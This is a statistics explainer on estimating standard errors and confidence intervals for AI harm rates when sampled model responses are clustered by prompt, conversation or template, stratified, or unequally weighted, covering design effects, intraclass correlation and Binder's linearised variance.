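# Standard errors for harm rates estimated from clustered and stratified samples of model outputs

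## What a harm rate measures and how the responses are sampled

A harm rate is the share of an AI model's responses that meet a stated definition of harmful. Developers estimate harm rates before release by running the model on test prompts, and after release by examining a sample of real traffic. Labelling every response would usually cost too much, so a developer might take 4,000 responses and have a judge label each one harmful or not. The judge can be a person but is more often another language model. If the judge labels 12 responses harmful, the estimated rate is 0.3%. The developer then needs to know how far that estimate could be from the true rate.

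Even small harm rates matter for a popular chatbot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate that with a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million probability of harm leads to about one harmful output a day. At the same volume, raising the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% raises the number of harmful outputs from 1,000 to 5,000 a day.

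Real samples of responses are seldom independent draws, though the textbook formula treats the 4,000 responses that way. Several responses share a prompt, a conversation or a user, and developers often sample risky traffic more heavily than routine traffic. Survey statisticians have long worked with similar samples, since they interview whole households and oversample small regions. They typically use the linearised standard error, which David Binder put in a general form in 1983. To calculate it, they approximate a complicated estimator with a weighted sum, then apply the variance formula for the actual sampling design to that sum.

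Using the tool requires knowing exactly what the developer sampled and from what, and published evaluations rarely include this information. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models. Only one result in them had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none had the information about dependence between responses needed to interpret it.

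### A log and a sample from it

One week's log of a chatbot's use might cover 500,000 users, 2 million conversations, and 10 million prompts with one response each. The developer wants to know what share of those 10 million responses were harmful. These responses are the target population, meaning the set of responses (or the process producing them) that the estimated rate should describe. The sampling frame is the list the developer draws from, here the list of logged conversations. The frame and the target population can differ, for instance if some users have opted out of logging.

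Suppose a classifier has flagged 20,000 of the 2 million conversations as risky. The developer randomly draws 1,000 of the flagged conversations and 1,000 of the other 1,980,000, and sends every response in them to the judge, which produces 10,000 labels if each conversation has five responses. The flagged and unflagged conversations are two strata, which are parts of the frame that the developer fixes in advance and samples separately. Each conversation is a cluster, a group of responses that enter the sample together. It is also the primary sampling unit, the unit drawn at the first stage and so the level at which the draws are independent. If the developer had drawn users first and then a few conversations from each, the user would have been the primary sampling unit.

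A unit's inclusion probability is the chance that the sampling procedure picks it. This is 1,000/20,000, or 1 in 20, for a flagged conversation and 1 in 1,980 for an unflagged one. The sampling weight is one divided by the inclusion probability, so a harmful response from a flagged conversation represents 20 responses in the log, and one from an unflagged conversation represents 1,980. The unweighted share of harmful labels among the 10,000 would be a poor estimate of the rate in the log, because flagged conversations make up half of the sample but only 1% of the traffic.

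Harm rates in real traffic vary enough by topic to make such strata worthwhile. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures how often conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai have the potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting the user's picture of reality. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for this. The rate was minimal in software development, which made up roughly 40% of interactions. A shift in the mix of topics could therefore change the overall rate even if the model stayed the same, so a harm rate is hard to interpret unless its target population is stated.

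The primary sampling unit can be harder to identify in red-teaming than in a log. Red-team testers try to provoke harmful output, and a skilled tester adapts each attempt to the last reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes this way has run one trial. The unit is then the whole campaign, and an independent replication has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

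### The interval for independent draws

If the developer repeated the whole procedure many times, drawing a new sample each time, the estimates would vary. The standard error is the standard deviation of those estimates. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from one sample by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of such repetitions. Its coverage is the percentage of repetitions in which it actually does. A nominal 95% interval that captures the true rate only 80% of the time under-covers, and anyone who relies on it will be too confident in the estimate.

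For n independent responses with an observed harm rate p, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

This is the iid ("independent and identically distributed") interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it as a special case of a rule that gives the standard error of any average score as √(variance/n), where n is the number of scores. When every score is 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p). For 12 harmful responses in 4,000, the standard error is about 0.086 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0.13% to 0.47%.

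The formula is valid only if the draws are independent, every response in the target population had the same chance of selection, and the judge's labels are right. The sample must also contain enough harmful responses for the estimate to be roughly normally distributed, because the 1.96 comes from the normal distribution.

The iid interval also assumes that all draws have the same probability of harm, but this still allows some prompts to be much riskier than others. If the developer draws 4,000 prompts independently and takes one response to each, every draw has the same chance of yielding harm before its prompt is known, so the iid interval is fine for that sample.

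The formula doesn't account for responses that share a prompt or conversation. It gives the same interval whether the 12 harmful responses came from 12 unrelated conversations or from one long conversation, since p and n are the same. But if they all came from one conversation, a fresh draw of conversations would very likely have missed it and produced an estimate of zero. The true standard error is therefore much larger than the formula's. The two differ by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance under simple random sampling.

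### Harm per response, per prompt, per conversation and per user

In a small example log of 100 users, 200 conversations and 1,000 responses, ten responses are harmful. Eight are in one user's conversation, and the other two are in separate conversations with a second user. The harm rate is 1% per response, 1.5% per conversation and 2% per user. All three are correct, but the rate per response measures how much of the model's output is harmful, while the rate per user measures what share of users received any harmful output. Published figures can differ by much more, as in an estimate OpenAI made about users' messages rather than harmful responses. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, according to heise's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*.

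In a log each prompt normally has one response, so the per-prompt and per-response rates agree. They separate in tests where the developer samples several responses to each prompt and counts the prompt as harmful if any of them is. Write θ for the probability that a single response to a given prompt is harmful. The probability of at least one harmful response among k is then

1 − (1 − θ)^k

If θ is 0.1% for every prompt, about 0.5% of prompts will count as harmful with five responses each, and practically all of them will with 10,000. If instead one prompt in a thousand always produces harm and the others never do, the rate per response is again 0.1%, but the rate per prompt stays at 0.1% no matter how many responses the developer samples. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the harm is spread over the prompts.

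Angell and colleagues measured how large the gap can be. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to trick the models into complying. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced one response by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word or word fragment. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses per request, 74.0% of the requests yielded at least one harmful response. Some of the increase may come from the change in decoding method, though the share also rose steadily as the number of random samples grew. Qwen2.5-7B went from the same 1.6% to 63.9%. The two models tied under greedy decoding but differed by about ten percentage points after 10,000 samples, which is a good reason to distrust any per-prompt rate reported without k, the number of responses drawn per prompt.

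*Who's in Charge?* estimates that about 76,000 in every 100 million conversations have severe potential for reality distortion, a rate of 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. This per-conversation rate does not directly show how many individual responses were at fault, because a conversation counts once whether the problem appears in one reply or fifty.

### The Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how this confusion arises. A model card is a document describing a model and its test results. According to Kaur's account of the card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. In four cases, the model produced a response that was scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal.

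Counted per prompt, the result is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%. If the prompts are independent draws, the exact binomial 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. The iid formula, which uses the normal approximation, would give 0.03% to 2.4%, so the approximation is rough with only four events. This 1.2% rate applies to prompts of this kind when the model gets five tries at each.

The published numbers do not determine the rate per response, because the judge scored 1,640 responses but the 4 is a count of flagged prompts. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives 0.24%, which is right only if each flagged prompt had exactly one harmful response among its five. If all five were harmful every time, the count would be 20 and the rate 1.2%. Kaur notes that, according to the card, the model went wrong in about half of the sampled responses to one of the flagged prompts. Harmful responses were therefore clustered in at least that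 case, and even a known count out of 1,640 would not have justified the iid interval. Kaur adds that the rate per response is closer to a claim about deployment than the rate per prompt, because users receive responses.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2*, described the result of its internal red-teaming evaluation even less precisely, saying that the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. A reader cannot calculate a confidence interval for this ratio without knowing the counts and what was counted.

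### Which prompts are drawn, and what the model generates

Two things could have come out differently in an evaluation like Claude 2's. Anthropic might have used other prompts, and the model might have generated other responses to the same ones. Miller separates the two contributions to the variance. Let each of n independently drawn prompts have its own probability of harm θ, and let the developer sample K responses to each. The variance of the estimated rate is then

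[Var(θ) + E(θ(1 − θ))/K] / n

where Var(θ) measures how much the prompts differ from one another and E(θ(1 − θ)) is the average variance from generation within a prompt. Raising K shrinks only the second term. Once that term is small beside the first, further responses to the same prompts add almost nothing, and the developer needs more prompts.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts produce harmful responses half of the time and the rest never do, so the harm rate per response is 0.5%. With one response per prompt, the between-prompt and within-prompt variance terms are almost equal, at about 0.0025 each. Sampling five responses per prompt reduces the within-prompt term to 0.0005. This requires five times as much labelling but reduces the standard error by less than a quarter, from 0.22 to 0.17 percentage points.

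Whether the first term belongs in the calculation depends on the target population. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, treat the prompts as fixed and ask only about the model's behaviour on them. Each prompt has an unknown θ, a judge scores each response 0 or 1, and the only uncertainty comes from having seen a finite number of generations. Miller instead treats the prompts as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of possible prompts, and aims to estimate the average over that population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguish the same two targets for test scores. They call performance on the given questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider universe of similar questions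 generalized accuracy.

In the invented example, the standard error is 0.07 percentage points for the fixed set of prompts and 0.17 for the wider universe. Pooling all 5,000 labels in the iid formula gives 0.10. That is too large for the fixed set, because it includes variation between prompts that the developer did not draw at random, and too small for the wider universe, because, as Miller warns, several answers to one question are not independent draws. NIST's announcement *New Report* shows the first error in real data. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the simple method gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than a valid method did.

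Samples from a log allow the same choice. On the finite-population view, last week's 10 million responses are a fixed list, and each has a fixed label even if nobody has looked at it. The only randomness is in which conversations the developer draws, so labelling the whole log would give a standard error of zero. On the process view, the log is one outcome of a process in which users arrive, type prompts and receive responses, and the target is the long-run rate of that process. Even a fully labelled log then leaves some error, and a forecast for next week also assumes that the process stays the same.

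For log samples, the choice of target often makes little difference to the standard error. When the developer draws only a small fraction of the conversations, and the process produces conversations independently of each other, the two standard errors nearly coincide, because almost all of the error comes from the conversations left out of the sample. The choice matters more for a benchmark, because the developer runs every prompt in it. Variation between prompts then counts in full if the target extends beyond the fixed list of prompts, and not at all if the target is the list itself.

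## How shared prompts and unequal weights enlarge the error

Ten responses to each of 400 prompts need as much labelling as one response to each of 4,000 prompts, but they usually give a less precise harm rate for the wider population of prompts. The design effect measures this loss of precision. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers tested on several texts by the same person.

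### From correlated labels to a design effect

Each response has a label of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, so each label has variance p(1 − p), where p is the overall harm rate. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same prompt. The covariance of those labels is ρp(1 − p).

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. A prompt with m responses has m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so its number of harmful responses has variance

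m·p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)·ρp(1 − p) = m·p(1 − p)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The prompts are independent draws, so these variances simply add up across prompts. With n responses in total, dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the estimated harm rate:

[p(1 − p)/n] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the dot is the iid variance, and 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the iid interval is fine. If ρ is 1, all m responses to a prompt get the same label, the design effect is m, and the developer learns no more than they would from one response per prompt.

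For harm labels, ρ depends only on how the prompts differ. Write p_i for the probability that a response to prompt i is harmful (the θ of the previous section). Given the prompt, the model generates its responses independently, so two of them are both harmful with probability p_i². Averaging p_i² over prompts and subtracting p² gives the covariance of the two labels, which is therefore Var(p_i). Hence

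ρ = Var(p_i) / (p(1 − p))

ρ is the share of the labels' total variance that lies between prompts. The result agrees with Miller's split of the variance into a between-prompt term, ρp(1 − p), and a generation term, which is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) for a single response.

When harm is rare, the intraclass correlation ρ is roughly the probability that a second response to a prompt is harmful, given that the first was. The exact probability is p + (1 − p)ρ, an identity that Noonan (2026) uses in *The Exceedance Design Effect* to study extreme thresholds. A developer can therefore get a rough estimate of ρ by taking prompts that have produced harm once and checking how often they do so again.

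### When a few prompts produce all the harm

Suppose 2% of prompts produce harm half the time and the rest never do, so the harm rate is 1%. The variance of p_i is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049, and p(1 − p) is 0.0099, so their ratio, ρ, is about 0.495. Ten responses per prompt then give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.495, or about 5.5.

With 400 prompts and 4,000 responses, the iid formula gives a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. The true standard error is 0.37 points, and the effective sample size is about 730. A developer who observed a rate of exactly 1% and used the iid formula would report an interval of 0.7% to 1.3%, but the true standard error gives about 0.3% to 1.7%. Even the wider interval is approximate, because a sample of 400 prompts would contain about eight risky ones, too few for the estimate to be very close to normally distributed.

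An overall harm rate of 1% can give any ρ from 0 to 1, depending on how harm is spread across prompts. If every prompt had a 1% chance of producing harm, ρ would be 0. If a tenth of the prompts produced harm a tenth of the time and the rest never did, ρ would be 0.09, and ten responses per prompt would give a design effect of 1.8. If 1% of prompts always produced harm and the rest never did, ρ would be 1 and the design effect would be 10.

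Angell and colleagues found a low but non-zero probability of harm for many requests, so the assumption that the other 98% of prompts never produce harm is too simple for real models. Relaxing it hardly changes the calculation, though. If those prompts produce harm once in a thousand responses, the harm rate rises to 1.1%, ρ falls to 0.45 and the design effect falls to 5.0. The few very risky prompts still account for nearly all of the variance.

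The value of ρ also limits how much precision a developer can gain by sampling more responses to the same prompt. Together, m responses to one prompt are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent responses, which approaches 1/ρ as m grows. In the example, this limit is about two. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same limit to repeated ratings by a language-model judge. In its data, ten ratings of one item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

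### What happens to coverage

An iid interval extends 1.96 iid standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the true standard error is √deff times as large, where deff is the design effect, the interval extends only 1.96/√deff true standard errors. For a normally distributed estimate, its coverage is then

2Φ(1.96/√deff) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

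| Design effect | Factor by which the iid interval is too narrow | Coverage of a nominal 95% iid interval | Effective size of 4,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 95% | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 83% | 2,000 |
| 3.4 | 1.84 | 71% | 1,180 |
| 5.5 | 2.35 | 60% | 730 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 49% | 440 |

At a design effect of 2, about one interval in six misses the true rate, although the developer expects only one in twenty to miss it. In the concentrated-harm example, two in five intervals miss it.

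Large clusters can enlarge the standard error even when ρ is small. Kaur points out that benchmark writers often generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so each family is also a cluster. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The true ρ within such families is uncertain. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a request's harm probability by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that responses to paraphrases may resemble each other less than repeated responses to one prompt do.

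Conversations and users also contribute different numbers of responses. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests replacing m with the average cluster size, but this can be badly wrong if a few clusters are very large. Noonan gives the standard replacement, the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. For 90 conversations of five responses and 10 conversations of 55, the average size is 10, but Noonan's expression gives 32.5. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 4.2 instead of 1.9. The expression assumes that a conversation's length is unrelated to its chance of harm, which a developer would have to check for a chat log.

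The correlation must also be calculated from the final yes-or-no labels, not from the scores that a judge often produces first. Angell and colleagues, for example, used a judge that gave scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. Noonan shows that scores can be uncorrelated within a cluster while the labels made from them are strongly correlated. In a test on SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark, the scores of questions about the same paragraph had an estimated correlation of almost exactly zero. When Noonan converted the scores to labels with a cutoff at the 90th percentile, the correlation was 0.064. On another set of documents, the correlation of the labels fell as the cutoff rose, so about 1,000 rows were equivalent to 217 independent ones with the cutoff at the median and 621 with it at the 95th percentile. A developer who changes the definition of harm,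 such as by raising the cutoff, therefore has to estimate ρ again.

### Clustered standard errors in practice

A developer does not need to know ρ in advance if the sample contains enough clusters. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take the correlation from the data. The squared clustered standard error is

SE² = SE²(iid) + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where s_i and s_j are the scores of two different responses in the same cluster, s̄ is the overall mean, and the sum runs over all such ordered pairs. Two harmful responses in one cluster add a large positive product. The linearised standard error extends this idea to weights, strata and ratios.

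Suppose a judge finds 40 harmful responses in a sample of 4,000, with ten responses sampled for each of 400 prompts. The clustered standard error is 0.35 percentage points if eight prompts produced five harmful responses each, and 0.15 if 40 prompts produced one each. The iid formula gives 0.16 in both cases.

In 2024 Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On the reading test RACE-H it was 1.10. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, so clustering inflates the error less. Squaring the three ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. By the coverage formula, a nominal 95% interval based on the naive DROP error would contain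 the true score about 48% of the time.

### Fewer templates, same interval

Miller compared two formulas on one set of questions, whereas Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew the questions repeatedly and measured how often the intervals failed. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school maths problems in which each template has many variants. Qiu generated 64 answers to each problem with a small maths model, then simulated evaluations of 100 problems with 16 answers each. The simulations varied only the number of templates, keeping the number of problems and the mix of difficulty fixed.

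| Design | Standard deviation of the score, in percentage points | Measured iid coverage | iid coverage by the formula, with ρ = 0.74 | Measured coverage of a cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 | 92% | 86% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 | 69% | 68% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 | 51% | 52% | 85% |

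The score's spread more than tripled while the average width of the iid interval stayed between 13.4 and 13.8 points, so the developer could not have detected the increase from the interval. The simple formula comes very close to the measured coverage for the two most concentrated designs. For the other two, it predicts lower coverage than was measured, mainly because Qiu drew templates without replacement from a limited pool, which makes the estimates vary less than the formula assumes.

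Qiu estimated the ρ of 0.74 in a pilot on 15 of the original questions behind the templates, then tested the predictions on the other 85. The square root of the design effect predicted that using ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, but the measured factor was 3.52. Qiu traced the gap to the 100-template design, whose draws used up a large part of the pool and so had an unusually small spread. A formula that accounted for the finite pool predicted 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and errors on single splits ranged from −13% to +16%.

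The simpler factor of 2.77 was the right one for correcting an interval, because the iid standard error also ignores the finite pool. Multiplying the iid error of about 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the actual 9.2. Intervals widened this way covered the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated designs. The pilot needed enough sources, because with six questions instead of 15, the prediction errors ranged from −38% to +20%.

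The cluster bootstrap in the table uses no pilot. It repeatedly draws whole templates with replacement from the evaluated sample, recomputes the score each time, and takes the interval from the spread of the results. It did much better than the iid interval, but ten templates were too few for it, and the method needs special corrections when there are few clusters.

Qiu's pilot correction also failed for pass@16, which credits the model if at least one of 16 answers to a problem is right. This score resembles a harm rate that counts prompts with any harmful response. The widened intervals had only 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten. This may be partly because the pilot estimated ρ very poorly for this score, with values between 0 and 0.61 across splits. A correction that works for harm per response may therefore be unreliable for developers who report harm per prompt.

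Templates that came from the same original question caused another problem. In Qiu's first analysis, most of the pilot's questions also appeared, at another difficulty level, in the data meant to check the pilot. Separating them left the ordinary score unchanged but lowered the coverage for pass@16. Red-team prompts also often start from a short list of seed requests, so a developer should keep all variants of a seed in either the pilot or the checking data, not both.

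### When repositories are the clusters

Templates are an extreme case, since variants of one template are nearly the same problem. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, using the public results of 129 submitted systems. The median ρ within a repository was only 0.034. With 40 tasks, the standard deviation was 7.1 percentage points when the tasks were drawn at random and 9.0 when 20 came from each of two repositories. When all 40 came from one repository, iid coverage fell from 95% to 83%. The effect is noticeable despite the small ρ because 20 or 40 tasks share a cluster.

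The pilot here needed no new data because earlier systems had already produced it. Results from ten submissions predicted the typical increase in standard deviation for the other 119 to within 3%, provided the design used at least two repositories. Results from three submissions predicted it nearly as well. The widened intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. Cluster bootstrap intervals contained it 91% of the time with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one, because resampling a single repository always returns the same repository.

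A developer could similarly estimate ρ for a new model from harm tests of its predecessors. The estimate may not carry over well, because ρ varied from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the submissions, and Qiu warns that it is specific to each pairing of model and benchmark. Safety training could easily eliminate harmful outputs on most prompts and leave them concentrated in a few, which would raise ρ even as the harm rate fell.

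In Qiu's third experiment, a cluster correction worked because the simulated tests differed in their mix of problems. MATH-500 has no templates or other source labels, so Qiu grouped its problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty. When each simulated test took all the problems from 12 cells, treating the cells as clusters predicted the spread quite well (a factor of 3.14 against 2.87 measured), and the correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%. When Qiu instead fixed the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, iid coverage was 99% without the correction. The correction's success is therefore not evidence that the problems in a cell share a hidden source.

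The design effect formula applies whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason. In a harm test, prompts about one topic may look like a cluster only because the topic is risky. The developer can then avoid much of the error by fixing each topic's share of the sample, but this does not remove the correlation between ten responses to the same prompt.

### How large is ρ for harmful responses?

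The experiments by Miller and Qiu show that the formulas work on language-model data, but they test capabilities. Their values of ρ therefore describe right and wrong answers, and ρ for harm may be higher or lower. The disclosures that Kaur reviewed do not report ρ, although developers already have the data to calculate it.

Repeated refusal tests give a rough idea of ρ. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 responses per request, five at each of four temperatures. Larsen reports how consistent the decisions were but not ρ, which can be roughly estimated from the published averages. When anything short of a full refusal counted as unsafe, an average of 96.8% of the responses to a prompt shared that prompt's majority label. This puts the average variance within prompts between about 0.016 and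 0.031. The models' refusal rates, from 78.5% to 92.5%, imply an average total variance of about 0.14. After a small adjustment for having only 20 responses per prompt, ρ is between roughly 0.76 and 0.88.

At a ρ of 0.8, ten responses per prompt give a design effect of 8.2, and the iid interval covers the true rate about 51% of the time. This value of ρ needs some care because it depends on the test's design and labeling. A partial answer with warnings counts as unsafe here but may not be harmful, and mixing four temperatures adds variation within prompts that a test at one temperature would not have. Some of the variance between prompts is also variance between topics, since models complied fully with 45.9% of copyright requests, a higher rate than in any other category. Larsen's judge sometimes gave different labels to identical texts, which tends to lower the measured ρ. Still, only very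 large distortions would bring ρ down to the 0.1 that Kaur uses as an illustration for families of prompts.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted distributions to the harm probabilities of individual requests under adversarial prompting. Their 12 fits imply values of ρ from about 0.06 to 0.63.

The only directly reported within-prompt correlation (ρ) for repeated prompts to recent commercial models is for a harmless behaviour. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers, and recorded whether each response named a person. Each of the 120 prompts produced 20 responses, five per model. The estimated ρ was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 responses gave about as much precision as 407 independent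 ones. Pooling the models probably lowered ρ, since one named a person in 38.0% of its responses and another in 9.3%.

Researchers sometimes collect far more responses per prompt than these numbers justify. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of about 90 safety prompts at temperature 0 and treated them as independent trials, while conceding that any correlation would make the uncertainty look too small. Independence is a sensible assumption for the failure rate of a single prompt, but not for a pooled rate meant to cover other prompts. If ρ were 0.8, those roughly 9,000 responses would be as informative as about 112 independent ones. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater avoids most of this problem by resampling whole prompts to obtain the intervals. Sampling each prompt many times did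 suit the study's purpose, which was to find prompts on which a model fails only occasionally.

For a new test with several responses per prompt, a planning value of ρ between 0.5 and 0.8 seems safer than one near 0.1, though the evidence is limited. None of these studies measured how strongly harmful responses cluster within real conversations or users.

### Unequal weights and the gain from strata

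Weights can enlarge the error even if every response comes from a different prompt. Suppose the labels are independent and each has variance σ². The weighted rate is Σw_i y_i / Σw_i, where w_i is the sampling weight and y_i the label, and for fixed weights its variance is σ²Σw_i² / (Σw_i)². Dividing by σ²/n, the variance of an unweighted mean, gives

n·Σw_i² / (Σw_i)² = 1 + cv²

where cv is the coefficient of variation of the weights, or their standard deviation divided by their mean. This is Kish's factor for unequal weights. In the example log from the previous section, half of the sampled conversations have a weight of 20 and half have a weight of 1,980. The mean weight is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 980, so the factor is 1.96. On this reckoning the developer has thrown away almost half of the sample.

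If every cluster has the same size and ρ, and all responses in a cluster share one weight, the two design effects multiply. With five responses per conversation and a ρ of 0.3, the combined design effect would be 1.96 × 2.2, or about 4.3.

Kish's factor assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, because its derivation gives every label the same variance σ² whatever its weight. This is reasonable when weights vary for administrative reasons, but not when the developer samples some traffic more heavily because it is risky. Responses from flagged conversations then have small weights and highly variable labels, while responses with large weights are almost all harmless, so their labels vary little.

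The difference shows up in the same log when only one response is labeled from each of the 2,000 sampled conversations. If the classifier is useless, so that flagged and unflagged responses are harmful equally often, the design effect is 1.96, which matches Kish's factor. If instead 10% of flagged responses and 0.05% of unflagged ones are harmful, for an overall rate of about 0.15%, the design effect is 0.67. The weights are the same in both cases, but the second sample is more precise than a simple random sample of the same size.

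Part of that gain comes from stratification itself. The total variance of the labels is the variance within strata plus the variance between them. Because the developer knows how large each stratum is and fixes how many conversations to draw from it, differences between strata do not add to the error. In this example, sampling both strata in proportion to their size yields only a small gain, with a design effect of 0.93. The rest of the gain comes from labelling more of the flagged traffic, where the outcome is less predictable.

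Strata can also help after sampling. On SWE-bench, drawing repositories with equal probability made Qiu's unweighted scores 3 to 4 percentage points too low on average, because the repositories contain different numbers and kinds of tasks. Qiu then used post-stratification, reweighting the results to match the known mix of task difficulty. This removed most of the bias and cut the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every design, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random.

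## How the linearised standard error is computed

The clustering factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ assumes clusters of equal size, and Kish's factor for unequal weights assumes that the weights are unrelated to harm. A sample from a chat log usually violates both assumptions. The linearised standard error needs neither, because it is calculated directly from the variation between primary sampling units in the data.

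### Why a harm rate is a ratio

The weighted harm rate is

p̂ = Σ w_k y_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the sampling weight of response k and y_k is its label. The numerator estimates how many responses in the log are harmful, and the denominator estimates how many responses there are altogether.

If a developer takes ten responses to each of 400 prompts, the denominator of the harm rate is the same in every possible sample, so the rate is an ordinary average with an exact variance formula. If the developer draws 1,000 conversations from a log, the number of responses depends on which conversations are drawn, so the denominator varies as well as the numerator. The number of harmful responses and the total number of responses also tend to rise and fall together, because a long conversation tends to add more to both.

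The variance of a sum follows exactly from the variances and covariances of its parts, but the variance of a quotient depends on the full joint distribution of its numerator and denominator. A quotient can also be wrong on average. Suppose a log has three conversations, with 2, 2 and 8 responses, of which 0, 1 and 1 are harmful. The true harm rate is 2/12, or 16.7%. If the developer draws two of the three conversations at random, the possible estimates are 25%, 10% and 20%, which average 18.3%, even though the weighted counts of harmful responses and of all responses are both right on average. In large samples this bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error.

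The developer often knows how many responses the log contains and could divide by that number instead. The estimate would then be a plain weighted sum with an exact variance formula, but it would often be less precise. A sample with long conversations will usually contain more harmful responses, and dividing by the sample's own total corrects for this.

### Binder's method

David Binder's *On the Variances of Asymptotically Normal Estimators from Complex Surveys* (1983) gives a general method for avoiding the problem. *Variance Estimation from Complex Survey Data Using Linearization Method* (Demnati and Rao, 2014) sets out the method's steps, which are short when the estimator is a harm rate.

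Binder's starting point is an equation that the estimate solves, rather than a formula for the estimate. The harm rate p̂ is the value of p that solves

U(p) = Σ w_k (y_k − p) = 0

Each term w_k(y_k − p) is the weighted score of one response. Write P for the true rate in the log. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates U by a straight line through its value at P:

0 = U(p̂) ≈ U(P) + U′(P)·(p̂ − P)

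The derivative U′ is −Σw_k, so

p̂ − P ≈ U(P) / Σw_k

The error in the rate is now a weighted total, U(P), divided by a number that Binder's method treats as fixed. Survey statisticians have exact variance formulas for weighted totals under most designs. Hence

Var(p̂) ≈ (1/Σw_k) · Var(U(P)) · (1/Σw_k)

Statisticians call this form a sandwich because the variance of the score total has an inverse derivative on each side.

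For a harm rate, the Taylor expansion is exact because U(p) is linear in p. The approximation comes from treating Σw_k as fixed, although it varies between samples, and from using p̂ in the scores because P is unknown. Both steps add little error if the sample closely estimates the number of responses in the log.

Moving the divisor inside the sum gives each response a linearised value of

(y_k − p̂) / Σw

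The linearised value of response k is the rate at which the estimated harm rate p̂ changes as the weight of response k increases. In a sample of 60 equally weighted responses with a harm rate of 10%, it is 0.015 for a harmful response and −0.0017 for a harmless one.

The developer then multiplies each linearised value by the response's weight and adds up the results within each primary sampling unit. For unit i in stratum h, this gives

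z_hi = Σ w_k (y_k − p̂) / Σw

where the sum in the numerator covers only the responses in that unit and Σw covers the whole sample. The estimated variance is

v = Σ_h [n_h/(n_h − 1)] · Σ_i (z_hi − z̄_h)²

where n_h is the number of units drawn from stratum h and z̄_h is the average of their z values. The linearised standard error is the square root of v. Kott (2018), in *A design-sensitive approach to fitting regression models with complex survey data*, writes Binder's estimator in this form for regression models, and Stata's *Variance estimation* gives the same formula for the variance of a total.

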